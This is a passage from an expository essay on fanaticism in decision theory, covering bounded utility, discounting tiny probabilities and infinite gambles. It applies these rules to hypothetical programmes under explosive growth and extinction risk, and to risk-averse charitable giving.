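a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

Maximizing expected value implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit. A gamble with probability ε of producing value V, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of ε·V, which is greater than a certain value v once V is greater than v/ε. To beat saving one life for certain, a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of success has to save more than a million lives if it succeeds, and one with a chance of 1 in 10^100 has to save more than 10^100.

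A utility function that rises without limit is fanatical, however slowly it rises. With log utility, a one-in-a-million chance of multiplying consumption would be as good as the 1.81-fold rise under ordinary growth if the multiple were about 10^258,000. No one will ever be offered an increase that large, but log utility still counts as fanatical by this definition.

Wilkinson's main example, *Dyson's Wager*, uses an idea from the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. One hands out bednets and would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow infinitely many happy lives. The research has the higher expected value even if the donation has only a 1 in 10^100 chance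 of making it succeed, and this would still be true if the bednets saved a billion lives.

In Nick Bostrom's story of *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger without a weapon asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. If the victim thinks the promise has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, the mugger can promise more than a quadrillion times what the wallet is worth, so that handing it over has a higher expected value than keeping it. One sensible response is to trust larger promises less. If a promise ten times as large is less than a tenth as likely to be true, raising the offer lowers its expected value. This avoids the mugging but doesn't settle whether to accept fanaticism, which concerns a fixed probability and a growing prize. Some people reject fanaticism even when they have no doubts about the probability.

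### Fifty thousand good trades

Giving up expected value isn't enough to avoid fanaticism, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9 percent, and otherwise nothing. He then keeps making offers, each multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

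| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.67% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 in 10^22 |

Each trade looks excellent because it offers ten times as many years of life for a tiny increase in risk, but anyone who accepts them all exchanges a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone who maximizes that number would never stop trading.

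Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of these properties:

- A *reckless* theory prefers a tiny chance of a large enough prize to any certain good. This is almost the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- A *timid* theory sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower probability in return for a larger prize, no matter how large. This has to happen however strictly we define "slightly".
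- A *non-transitive* theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

The proof is short. If a theory isn't timid, for any ticket there is a better one that offers a larger prize at a slightly lower probability. A finite number of these steps can lower the probability from 100 percent to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

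Someone who rejects transitivity can approve every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But the devil could charge them a little for each trade and again to swap the last ticket for the first. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to accept non-transitivity, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take it more seriously.

### What a ceiling gives up

Bounded utility, which economists often use for valuing consumption, is a timid theory. For example, suppose n extra years of life have a utility of n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Someone with this utility function accepts the devil's first three trades, which leave them with a 99.7 percent chance of 1,000 years. They would refuse the fourth even if it offered infinitely many years, because its expected utility would be 0.996006, compared with 0.996007 for the ticket they hold. If utility approached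 the ceiling more slowly, they would accept more trades, but they would still eventually refuse one.

A ceiling has stranger effects in other cases. Suppose ten billion years of happy life brings someone very close to the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas offer this person a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads but adds one second to the misery on tails. The person prefers the first, because the extra years add less utility than the extra second takes away.

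Timid theories also have to reject changes that look like obvious improvements. Suppose a raffle has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new version has the same chance of winning, but a win saves 10,000 lives 99 percent of the time and 999 lives otherwise. In the next version, a win saves 100,000 or 998 lives with the same odds, and so on. After 1,000 changes, a win saves 10^1,003 lives 99 percent of the time and nobody otherwise. The chance of saving anyone has fallen only from 10 to 9.9 percent. A theory that ranks the original raffle at least as high as the last one must either reject one of the changes or give up transitivity.

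A ceiling on utility doesn't even prevent unlikely possibilities from determining which policy is best. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a near-perfect society whose historians can't rule out that an earlier generation hid a terrible past. Suppose the world's total value, n, is 1,000 if the historical records are true and 1 if they are false, and utility is again n/(n + 1). An extra unit of value then adds about 167,000 times as much utility if the records are false. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that they are false, a policy that helps people only in that case has higher expected utility than one that helps ten times as many people if the records are true.

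### Scale and ancient Egypt

Another of Wilkinson's arguments against theories that avoid fanaticism is that multiplying every outcome by the same positive number shouldn't change which option is better. Bounded utility violates this principle. With the function above, a 60 percent chance of 10 units has an expected utility of 0.545, which is better than the 0.5 from 1 unit for certain. If we multiply both amounts by 100, the certain option is better, with 0.990 against 0.599.

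Counting later units for less would be reasonable for money or apples, since each extra one matters less the more we have. Wilkinson argues that it makes no sense for moral value, because each unit of value is by definition worth as much as any other. A supporter of bounded utility can reply that the utility curve represents caution about risk, not a belief that later units are worth less. But this caution has to be extreme to keep utility below a ceiling.

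A theory can avoid the problem of scale by ignoring probabilities below a threshold, but this makes it extremely sensitive to small differences in probability near the threshold. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, one option would create 10^80 lives if it succeeded, with a probability of success just below the threshold, and the other would create one life, with a probability just above it. The theory never ranks the first option higher, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent.

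Wilkinson's *Egyptology objection* adapts an older argument from population ethics. If the aim is to raise the average quality of all lives in history, whether to have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Applying a bounded utility function to the total value of the world creates a similar dependence. Suppose the choice is between 1 unit for certain and a 30 percent chance of 10 units. If the rest of history adds up to zero, the certain unit has the higher expected utility, 0.5 compared with 0.27. If ancient Egypt contributed 100 units, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 0.99037 compared with 0.99020, although neither option affects ancient Egypt.

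Theories that ignore tiny probabilities can pass this test, because adding a known amount to every outcome doesn't change their rankings. But uncertainty about distant events can change them. Kosonen illustrates this in *Tiny probabilities of great value* with a planet about 500 light-years away. A small example with invented numbers works the same way. One option on Earth creates one happy life for certain, and the other has a 20 percent chance of creating six. Suppose the distant planet has no happy lives in the cases where the gamble would pay off. In the other cases it has one, two, three, four or five, each with an overall probability of 16 percent. The table shows the probability of each total number of happy lives across both planets.

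| Total happy lives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain option | 20% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Gamble | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 20% |

The only difference is that the gamble is more likely to produce six lives and less likely to produce only one. It therefore has *stochastic dominance*, meaning that it is at least as likely as the alternative to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Almost all decision theorists accept that a dominant option is better. The same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance of creating about a million lives, if the number of lives on the other planet is uncertain enough. Someone who would reject that gamble on its own must then accept it because of a planet they can't affect.

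In this example, the gamble pays off exactly when the other planet is empty. Wilkinson's version doesn't need such a link, but it needs uncertainty with very heavy tails, such as a Cauchy distribution. A one-in-a-million gamble then dominates saving one life if half the probability lies within a million lives of the distribution's centre and the rest lies farther out.

Suppose the uncertainty concerns the ancient Indus Valley instead, and years of research could remove it. Under a theory that rejects fanaticism but passes the test of adding a known amount, the gamble is better than the certain option before the research, but no better after it, whatever the research finds. Someone who follows the theory knows how they would change their mind, but mustn't change it yet. Wilkinson considers this *Indology objection* the most serious one to rejecting fanaticism, and concludes that "the cure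 is worse than the disease".

### Monton's case for ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the opposite view. He calls it *Nicolausian discounting*, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero.

Monton's argument starts from a common defence of expected value. If someone faces the same gamble often enough, their average result will almost certainly be close to its expected value. But we each live only once, and a lifetime is so short that this defence helps little when the chance of success is tiny. Someone who took a gamble every second for 80 years would take about 2.5 billion. If each had a 1 in 10^21 chance of success, the chance of ever winning would be about one in 400 billion.

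Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for choices about one's own life, but thinks it has less for moral choices. How well the world goes depends on many people's decisions, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed. This reply works best when the gambles are independent. But everyone who funds positronium research is betting on the same fact about the universe, so if the universe has the wrong structure, they all fail.

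Wilkinson also doubts our intuitions about which probabilities are negligible. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These people treated a 1 percent risk as if it were zero, which is clearly a mistake.

Nicolausian discounting also needs a rule for what counts as one outcome. A 50 percent chance of ten happy years looks far too likely to ignore, but those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) makes a similar point about lotteries in which every outcome is improbable but none should be ignored.

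Beckstead and Thomas suggest *tail discounting* as a better version. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. The result no longer depends on how outcomes are divided, but it is still extremely sensitive at the threshold.

Small risks can also add up. If each car journey has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone who doesn't wear a seatbelt, the total risk over 50,000 journeys is almost 5 percent. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, accepts that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge prize. The distinction seems reasonable, because a person can treat seatbelts as one policy covering a lifetime of journeys, while most speculative gambles never add up to a substantial chance of success.

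### Tarsney's use of background uncertainty

Christian Tarsney has proposed a way to limit fanaticism without choosing a threshold. Kosonen describes the proposal as making stochastic dominance the only requirement of rationality. In a straight choice between one life for certain and a tiny chance of a huge number of lives, neither option dominates, so a rational person may choose either.

Background uncertainty reduces this freedom. If people are uncertain enough about the total value of everything they can't affect, the option with the higher expected value becomes dominant, as in the table above. This happens less easily when the probability of success is tiny. With Wilkinson's Cauchy distribution, a spread of a billion lives makes some one-in-a-billion gambles compulsory when the alternative is to save one life. If the chance is far smaller than that, no prize is large enough to make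 the gamble compulsory with the same spread.

This compromise is attractive but isn't very restrictive in practice. Wilkinson reports Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about life elsewhere in the universe is large enough to require us to take many gambles with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and probably lower. Under the proposal, the right choice also depends on uncertainty about events that nobody can influence, which is absurd according to the Egyptology objection.

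*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) also argues that the debate has focused too much on tiny probabilities and too little on tiny *changes* in probability. For example, a voter's preferred candidate may have about an even chance of winning, and one vote changes that chance only slightly. Someone who objects to letting tiny probabilities outweigh a certain benefit would presumably also object to letting tiny changes in probability outweigh it.

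But always ignoring tiny chances can lead to a certain loss. Suppose someone always prefers a sure gain of one unit to avoiding a loss that has a probability of 0.1 percent or less, however large the loss. The future could turn out in 1,000 equally likely ways, each worth 1,001 units to them. They would accept a trade that adds one unit to every case and removes 1,001 units from case 1. They would also accept the same trade for case 2, case 3, and so on. After 1,000 trades, every case has gained 1,000 units and lost 1,001, so the person is certain to be one unit worse off.

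Bounded utility and tail discounting avoid fanaticism, but only because they sometimes give great weight to tiny changes in probability. Tarsney concludes that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite, and favours a middle position in which people may have no settled preference between some gambles.

### Russell and Isaacs on infinite prospects

The main case against fanaticism comes from gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. In the *St. Petersburg game*, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n flips, the prize is 2^n happy lives. The expected number of lives is

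1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Every possible prize is finite, so someone who maximizes expected lives values the game more than anything it could actually pay.

Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs (2021) showed how to exploit such a person. In Kosonen's example, the person starts with a St. Petersburg game that pays one extra life whatever happens. After learning the result, they can pay 100 dollars to exchange it for a new St. Petersburg game without the extra life. They will always accept, because any finite result is worth less to them than the new game. Knowing this, they would rather pay 50 dollars beforehand to prevent the offer. They would then be paying to keep a game they could have kept for free by refusing to trade.

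Giving up expected value doesn't solve the problem. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory has its own version of the game. For any prize, a reckless theory ranks a one-half chance of some larger prize above getting the first for certain. It also ranks a one-quarter chance of some third prize above getting the second for certain, and so on. The theory then ranks a game that offers all these chances together above each of the game's possible results.

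Russell and Isaacs take such paradoxes as a reason to bound utility. Tarsney notes that their argument doesn't strictly require a single bound, because it still allows some kinds of good to take absolute priority over others, as long as utility is bounded within each kind.

Infinite games also pose a problem for an argument in favour of fanaticism. The distant-planet example relies on stochastic dominance and *separability*, the principle that uncertainty about things we can't affect shouldn't change our choices. Russell showed that the two principles contradict each other when there are infinitely many outcomes.

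To see why, compare the St. Petersburg game with one that always pays one life less. The worse game has a one-half chance of paying 1, a one-quarter chance of paying 3, a one-eighth chance of paying 7, and so on. Separability implies that playing the better game on two planets beats playing the worse one on both. But suppose the same coin decides both better games, so each pays 2^n and together they pay 2^(n+1). In the worse games, a second coin can decide which planet gets 1 life, while the other gets 2^(n+1) − 1. Each worse game still has the right probabilities, but together they also pay 2^(n+1). Two copies of the worse game are therefore exactly as good as two copies of the better one.

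A fanatic can remove the contradiction by limiting separability to independent gambles. Kosonen considers it an open question whether results about infinite games have any bearing on finite ones. As far as we know, nobody can offer a real St. Petersburg game with unlimited prizes, so it would be odd for the game to determine every finite decision.

Beckstead and Thomas also show that a reckless theory, combined with some weak assumptions, ranks any chance of an infinite good above any finite good. They imagine a future civilisation that could build a utopia and is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If it followed such a theory, it would still spend nearly all its resources looking for infinite value, and would continue even as its hopes faded, because it would never be completely certain that infinite value was impossible.

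### What each position must reject

The next table lists each position with a principle its supporters must give up. Supporters of every position except fanaticism and non-transitivity must also deny that a large enough prize always makes up for a slightly lower probability.

| Position | Principle it must reject |
|---|---|
| Fanaticism | If A is better than every possible result of B, then A is better than B |
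| Bounded utility | Adding the same known amount to every outcome never changes a ranking |
| Tail discounting | If A would be no better than B whatever we learned, A is no better than B now |
| Stochastic dominance as the only requirement | Uncertainty about things we can't affect never changes a ranking |
| Non-transitivity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C |

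A fanatic could keep the principle in the first row by rejecting the principle that A is at least as good as B if A's result is at least as good as B's whatever happens. Few people would want to give up the second principle to keep the first.

Fanaticism conflicts with the principle listed in its row of the table only when a gamble has infinitely many possible results. The alternatives have odd consequences in finite cases, but mostly for outcomes near a ceiling, probabilities near a threshold, or unusual kinds of background uncertainty. None of these problems seems decisive, so it is reasonable to remain unsure which position is right.

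This uncertainty may itself lead to fanaticism. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident in a theory with bounded utility and 1 percent confident in one where utility rises without limit. If they average the two utilities, as a forecaster averages growth models, the result also rises without limit. Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general version of this and note that we could treat it as an objection to averaging moral theories. One alternative is to follow only the theory that seems most likely.

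### Whether a 3 percent model is fanatical

A probability of 3 percent is not tiny by the standards of this debate. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000, one of the highest thresholds proposed. The weight on explosive growth in the running example is 300 times that threshold. People who reject fanaticism have no reason to ignore an explosive-growth model merely because its weight is 3 percent.

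But the probability of a scenario isn't the probability that someone's action will matter. The expected benefit of an action that helps only under explosive growth is

probability of explosive growth × probability that the action changes the outcome if it happens × value at stake.

A government programme might prevent a catastrophe in one out of ten cases of explosive growth. If the chance of explosive growth is 3 percent, the programme's overall chance of preventing the catastrophe is 0.3 percent, which is still far above Buffon's threshold. A single donation might have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe if explosive growth happens. Its overall chance is then 3 in 100 billion, although the donor and the government agree about the 3 percent.

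Whether the donation is worthwhile then depends on the value at stake. If the catastrophe would kill the eight billion people now alive, the donation saves 0.24 lives on average, so a donation that saves one life for certain is better. Tarsney quotes Bostrom's estimate that a future civilisation could support at least 10^52 lives. If we count all those lives, the speculative donation saves about 3 × 10^41 lives on average. It would still be better than saving one life for certain even if its chance of success were a trillion trillion times lower.

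Bostrom gives the estimate of 10^52 future lives only a 1 percent chance of being right, then considers reducing the risk of catastrophe by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 10^20. By these figures, the reduction is worth 10^30 lives. (Bostrom gives a figure equal to 10^20, which is too low.) The argument looks fanatical because the size of the future makes this tiny reduction outweigh almost anything else, not because of the 1 percent.

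A useful test is to lower the weight on the explosive model and see whether the decision ever changes. The earlier project costs 1 percent of output under ordinary growth and adds 10 percent under explosive growth. It raises mean output in year 30 at any weight above 0.007 percent. This break-even weight would be 0.18 percent if explosive growth stopped at 100 times today's output, and about 0.00002 percent if it stopped at a million times. A 3 percent weight is above break-even in all three cases, but someone whose weight is below break-even should reject the project.

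If output or value has no limit, the break-even weight on explosive growth is zero and the argument becomes fanatical. No evidence against explosive growth could then change the decision, because the evidence might be mistaken and the weight would therefore stay above zero. A forecaster who reaches this point should ask what justifies the unlimited stakes instead of debating whether the weight is 3 percent or 1 percent.

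Even a finite mean can depend on outcomes that are much less likely than the model weight suggests. In the earlier example with an uncertain explosive growth rate, the top 0.13 percent of cases supplied half of the explosive model's mean. With a 3 percent weight on the model, those cases have an overall probability of about one in 26,000, which is below Buffon's threshold. A forecaster should therefore report both the weight on the model and the probability of the outcomes that supply most of the mean.

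## Two decisions compared under every rule

Suppose a government in the running example is considering two programmes. Each would cost 0.5 percent of output in year 30 under ordinary growth and, for simplicity, nothing under explosive growth. Programme A would raise output under explosive growth by 1 percent. Programme B would cut the risk that explosive growth ends in human extinction from 10 to 5 percent. The weight on explosive growth is still 3 percent.

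| | Output under ordinary growth | Output under explosive growth, if people survive | Extinction risk under explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 1.811 | 2,620 | 10% |
| Programme A | 1.802 | 2,646 | 10% |
| Programme B | 1.802 | 2,620 | 5% |

Output is zero in extinction. Under Jones's utility functions, extinction has a utility of zero, and survivors have a utility of 6 + ln c when γ = 1 or 7 − 1/c when γ = 2, where c is consumption relative to today's.

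### Averaging output or utility

Take programme B at γ = 2. Under ordinary growth, its cost lowers utility from 6.4479 to 6.4452, a loss of about 0.0028. Under explosive growth, it adds 5 percentage points to the chance of having a utility of almost 7, a gain of 0.35. The change in expected utility is therefore

0.03 × 0.35 − 0.97 × 0.0028 = 0.0105 − 0.0027 = +0.0078,

so the government should approve it. The next table gives the same calculation for both programmes and all three measures.

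| What the government averages | Expected cost of either programme | Expected gain from A | Expected gain from B | Break-even weight for A | Break-even weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.0088 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 0.038% | 0.007% |
| Log utility | 0.0049 | 0.0003 | 0.021 | 36% | 0.7% |
| Utility at γ = 2 | 0.0027 | 0.0000001 | 0.010 | 99.9% | 0.8% |

Both programmes pass under expected output, but only B passes under either utility function. With log utility, B passes and A fails at any weight on explosive growth between 0.7 and 36 percent, so two forecasters who give it 1 percent and 30 percent should make the same decisions. A forecaster who gives it 0.5 percent would reject B under either utility function but approve it under expected output.

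A government that maximizes expected output would give up to 40 percent of ordinary output for programme A, and up to all of it for programme B. If it maximized expected log utility instead, it would give up at most 0.03 percent for A and 2.1 percent for B.

### Why a ceiling leaves the case for safety

Programme A gives a little more to people who are already extremely rich. At γ = 2, their utility is 6.9996 out of a possible 7, and another 1 percent of consumption adds about 0.000004. With log utility, 1 percent more consumption adds only about 0.01 at any level of wealth. Losing the same 1 percent in the ordinary world lowers expected utility by more than this gain raises it, once we account for how much more likely the ordinary world is.

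Programme B gives some people the whole utility of being alive instead of zero. A ceiling caps that utility without making it small. If output under explosive growth were infinite, A would be worth nothing at γ = 2, while B would still be worth 0.35 in the explosive world. At 2,620 times today's consumption, a year of life is worth about 18,000 years of consumption at γ = 2 and about 14 with log utility, compared with six today.

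The case for B therefore depends on how much better life is than extinction. At γ = 2, B would fail the expected-utility rule only if the ceiling were below about 1.8, rather than the 7 used here. A ceiling that low would make a year of life today worth less than a year of consumption.

The case for Programme B depends much less on how far explosive growth goes. If output stops at 10 times today's level, B's break-even weight is 1.8 percent by output, 1.2 percent by log utility and 0.8 percent at γ = 2, so B still passes under all three measures. Programme A's break-even weight by output rises to 9 percent at that cap, so A fails under expected output. With a 3 percent weight, A passes under expected output only if explosive growth reaches at least 33 times today's output. Unlike someone proposing B, anyone proposing a programme like A therefore has to defend a high cap.

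### Medians, regret and small probabilities

The remaining rules disagree more about B.

| Rule | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output | Approve | Approve |
| Expected log utility | Reject | Approve |
| Expected utility, γ = 2 | Reject | Approve |
| Median | Reject | Reject |
| Average output in the worst 5 percent of cases | Reject | Approve |
| Minimax regret, output or log utility | Approve | Approve |
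| Minimax regret, γ = 2 | Reject | Approve |
| Expected output, ignoring *scenarios* below 1 percent | Approve | Approve |
| Expected output, ignoring *changes in probability* below 1 percent | Approve | Reject |
| Expected utility (either function), ignoring *scenarios* below 1 percent | Reject | Approve |
| Expected utility (either function), ignoring *changes in probability* below 1 percent | Reject | Reject |

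Either programme lowers median output from 1.811 to 1.802, so both fail under the median rule. A would pass if explosive growth had a weight above 56 percent. B would pass only at weights between 53 and 56 percent, where the lower extinction risk moves the median from ordinary to explosive growth. Above 56 percent, the median is 2,620 with or without B, so the rule gives no reason to prefer halving the risk of extinction.

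Choosing another quantile doesn't help much, because no quantile justifies approving both A and B. Using the 98th percentile means approving A and being indifferent to B, while using the 0.2nd percentile means approving B and being indifferent to A.

The average of the worst 5 percent of cases does better because it includes the extinction cases. That average is 1.703 without a programme, 1.694 with A and 1.748 with B. This rule therefore gives the same verdicts as bounded utility, but it doesn't require a utility function. Its break-even weight for B is 0.5 percent.

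To apply minimax regret, suppose the government knows the extinction risk within the explosive world but assigns no weights to the two worlds. With log utility, the regret is 0.005 from wrongly accepting A and 0.009 from wrongly rejecting it, so A passes under minimax regret but fails under expected log utility. For a yes-or-no decision with only two scenarios, minimax regret always gives the same answer as a 50 percent weight on each. Anything with a break-even weight below 50 percent therefore passes, including A at 36 percent.

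A rule that ignores probabilities below 1 percent must specify whether the threshold applies to scenarios or to the change in probability that an action makes. If it applies to scenarios, the rule excludes nothing here, because explosive growth has a probability of 3 percent. If it applies to changes, the rule rejects programme B. B raises the overall chance of survival by only 0.03 × 5, or 0.15 percentage points, which counts as zero and leaves only the programme's cost. Programme A's benefits still count, because they arise whenever growth is explosive and people survive, which has a probability of 2.7 percent. Someone who combined this second version with expected output would therefore fund A, which adds wealth for people who are already very rich, and reject B, which reduces the risk of extinction.

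B passes Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 on either reading. But if the government split B into 100 equal projects, each would change the chance of survival by about one in 67,000, and a rule that applies the threshold to changes would reject each one.

Tail discounting gives yet another answer. If it removes the best and worst 1 percent of outcomes, it discards every case of extinction, with or without B. The only benefit of B left in the calculation is that explosive growth makes up slightly more of the remaining cases and ordinary growth slightly less. That looks like a gain in wealth, so the rule approves B with log utility but rejects it at γ = 2.

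### Changing the cost and the size of the risk reduction

The conclusion about B is less secure if the programme costs more or is less effective. The table shows the break-even weight on explosive growth at γ = 2.

| Cost under ordinary growth | Risk falls by 5 points | Risk falls by 1 point | Risk falls by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of output | 0.16% | 0.8% | 7% |
| 0.5% of output | 0.8% | 3.8% | 28% |
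| 2% of output | 3.1% | 14% | 62% |

With a 3 percent weight, only three of these nine versions are worth choosing under expected utility. If B costs 0.5 percent of output, it is worth choosing only if it cuts the extinction risk by at least 1.3 percentage points, for example from 10 to 8.7 percent. If it cuts the risk by 5 points, it is worth up to 1.9 percent of output.

Log utility gives slightly lower break-even weights. At a weight of 3 percent, the only verdict in the table that changes is for the programme that costs 2 percent of output and cuts the risk by 5 points, which now passes. Under expected output, all nine versions pass because none has a break-even weight above 1.4 percent.

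At γ = 2, paying 0.1 percent of ordinary output is worthwhile if it raises the overall chance of survival by at least about one in 13,000. A government could use this figure to compare safety programmes that work in different scenarios, but it would first have to estimate how much each one reduces the risk. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which for a programme like B would matter more than the choice between the two utility functions.

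### Risk aversion in charitable giving

Research on real charities has found a similar split between rules. Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), published by Rethink Priorities, a research group that studies where donations do the most good, estimates how much good various projects do per $1,000 and then applies several kinds of risk aversion.

Someone who wants to *avoid the worst* gives extra weight to the worst states of the world, such as those where humanity loses its future. Someone with *difference-making risk aversion* gives extra weight to cases where their own donation achieves nothing or does harm. Someone with *ambiguity aversion* is more cautious when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Duffy modelled difference-making risk aversion in three ways, one of which also included ambiguity aversion.

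The next table shows some results at moderate levels of risk aversion. The scores are powers of ten, so a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Project | No risk aversion | Avoiding the worst | Avoiding the worst, with high ambiguity aversion | Difference-making |
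|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project against existential risk | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Conservative project against existential risk | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The existential-risk scores assume that the effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years. If they last 100 to 1,000 years, the risky project's score without risk aversion falls to 3, the same as the hen campaigns' score. The risky project is less likely than the conservative one to have any effect, and more likely to raise existential risk by mistake. Many of the inputs are guesses, so the changes of sign are more informative than the exact scores.

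We can apply the same two attitudes to programme B. One of Duffy's methods follows the philosopher Lara Buchak, who lists the possible results from worst to best, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and values the gamble at

x₁ + r(p₂)·(x₂ − x₁) + r(p₃)·(x₃ − x₂) + …,

where p₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as x₂. If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person uses a lower r, which reduces the influence of unlikely good results.

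Duffy's moderate level describes someone who needs at least a 5 percent chance of saving 1,000 people before they prefer it to saving 10 for certain. Duffy chose this level partly because about a third of the risk-averse people in a Twitter poll wanted a chance above 5 percent. This level implies that r(0.05) is 0.01, which fits the simple function r(p) = p^1.54.

At γ = 2, applying this function to the state of the world raises B's value from 0.008 to 0.012, because extinction is the worst result and now gets more weight. If we apply the function to the difference B makes instead, B's value is −0.0024, because the 0.15 percent chance of preventing extinction gets a weight of less than 0.005 percent, while the cost counts almost in full.

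With the same degree of caution, a government would therefore approve or reject B depending on whether it is cautious about the state of the world or about the difference it makes. The state of the world seems the better basis for a government acting on behalf of its people, since survivors have no reason to care which programme saved them. *Better difference-making views* also objects that difference-making risk aversion tends to favour doing nothing, because almost any action could backfire.

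The chance that B backfires also matters under ordinary expected utility. Suppose B might raise the extinction risk from 10 to 15 percent instead of cutting it to 5. At γ = 2, B is still worthwhile if the chance of this is below about 37 percent. One of the risk profiles in Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* counts harms five times as heavily as benefits. If the government gave the added extinction risk that weight, it could accept only a 12 percent chance of backfiring.

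### Discounting the most optimistic results

Rethink Priorities now uses a model with several such profiles to divide real donations. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000. One profile discounts the most optimistic results, giving full weight to everything up to the 97.5th percentile of a fund's estimated impact, 1 percent weight at the 99th percentile, and none above the 99.9th.

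Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* (2026) scores two funds for a donor who cares only about humans and gives some weight to the far future. Without risk aversion, the biosecurity fund Sentinel Bio scores about 10^31, and a fund run by the charity evaluator GiveWell scores 20,024. With the sceptical profile, GiveWell's score falls only slightly, to 19,796, but Sentinel Bio's becomes hugely negative. Nearly all of Sentinel Bio's expected benefit came from the top of the distribution, and the remaining outcomes are slightly more likely to be harmful than beneficial.

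This profile would also be very sensitive to the weight on explosive growth. For output in the original running example, without extinction risk, it gives means of 1.9, 3.7 and 24 at weights of 1, 2 and 3 percent, compared with ordinary means of 28, 54 and 80. The jump between 2 and 3 percent comes from the cutoff at the 97.5th percentile, which Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes as a judgment call that affects the results. The profile removes practically all of the benefit when applied to the difference programme B makes, since that benefit lies in the top 0.15 percent of cases.

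A donor who is unsure about risk aversion has to combine the profiles, and averaging them brings back the original problem. In one of Rethink Priorities' examples, a donor with $10 million is 80 percent confident in the sceptical profile and 20 percent confident in the one without risk aversion. Averaging the scores sends all the money to Sentinel Bio, because a fifth of 10^31 outweighs everything else. GiveWell would get the money only if the donor's confidence in the profile without risk aversion fell below about 4.4 percent. If each profile instead controls a share of the budget equal to the donor's confidence in it, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million.
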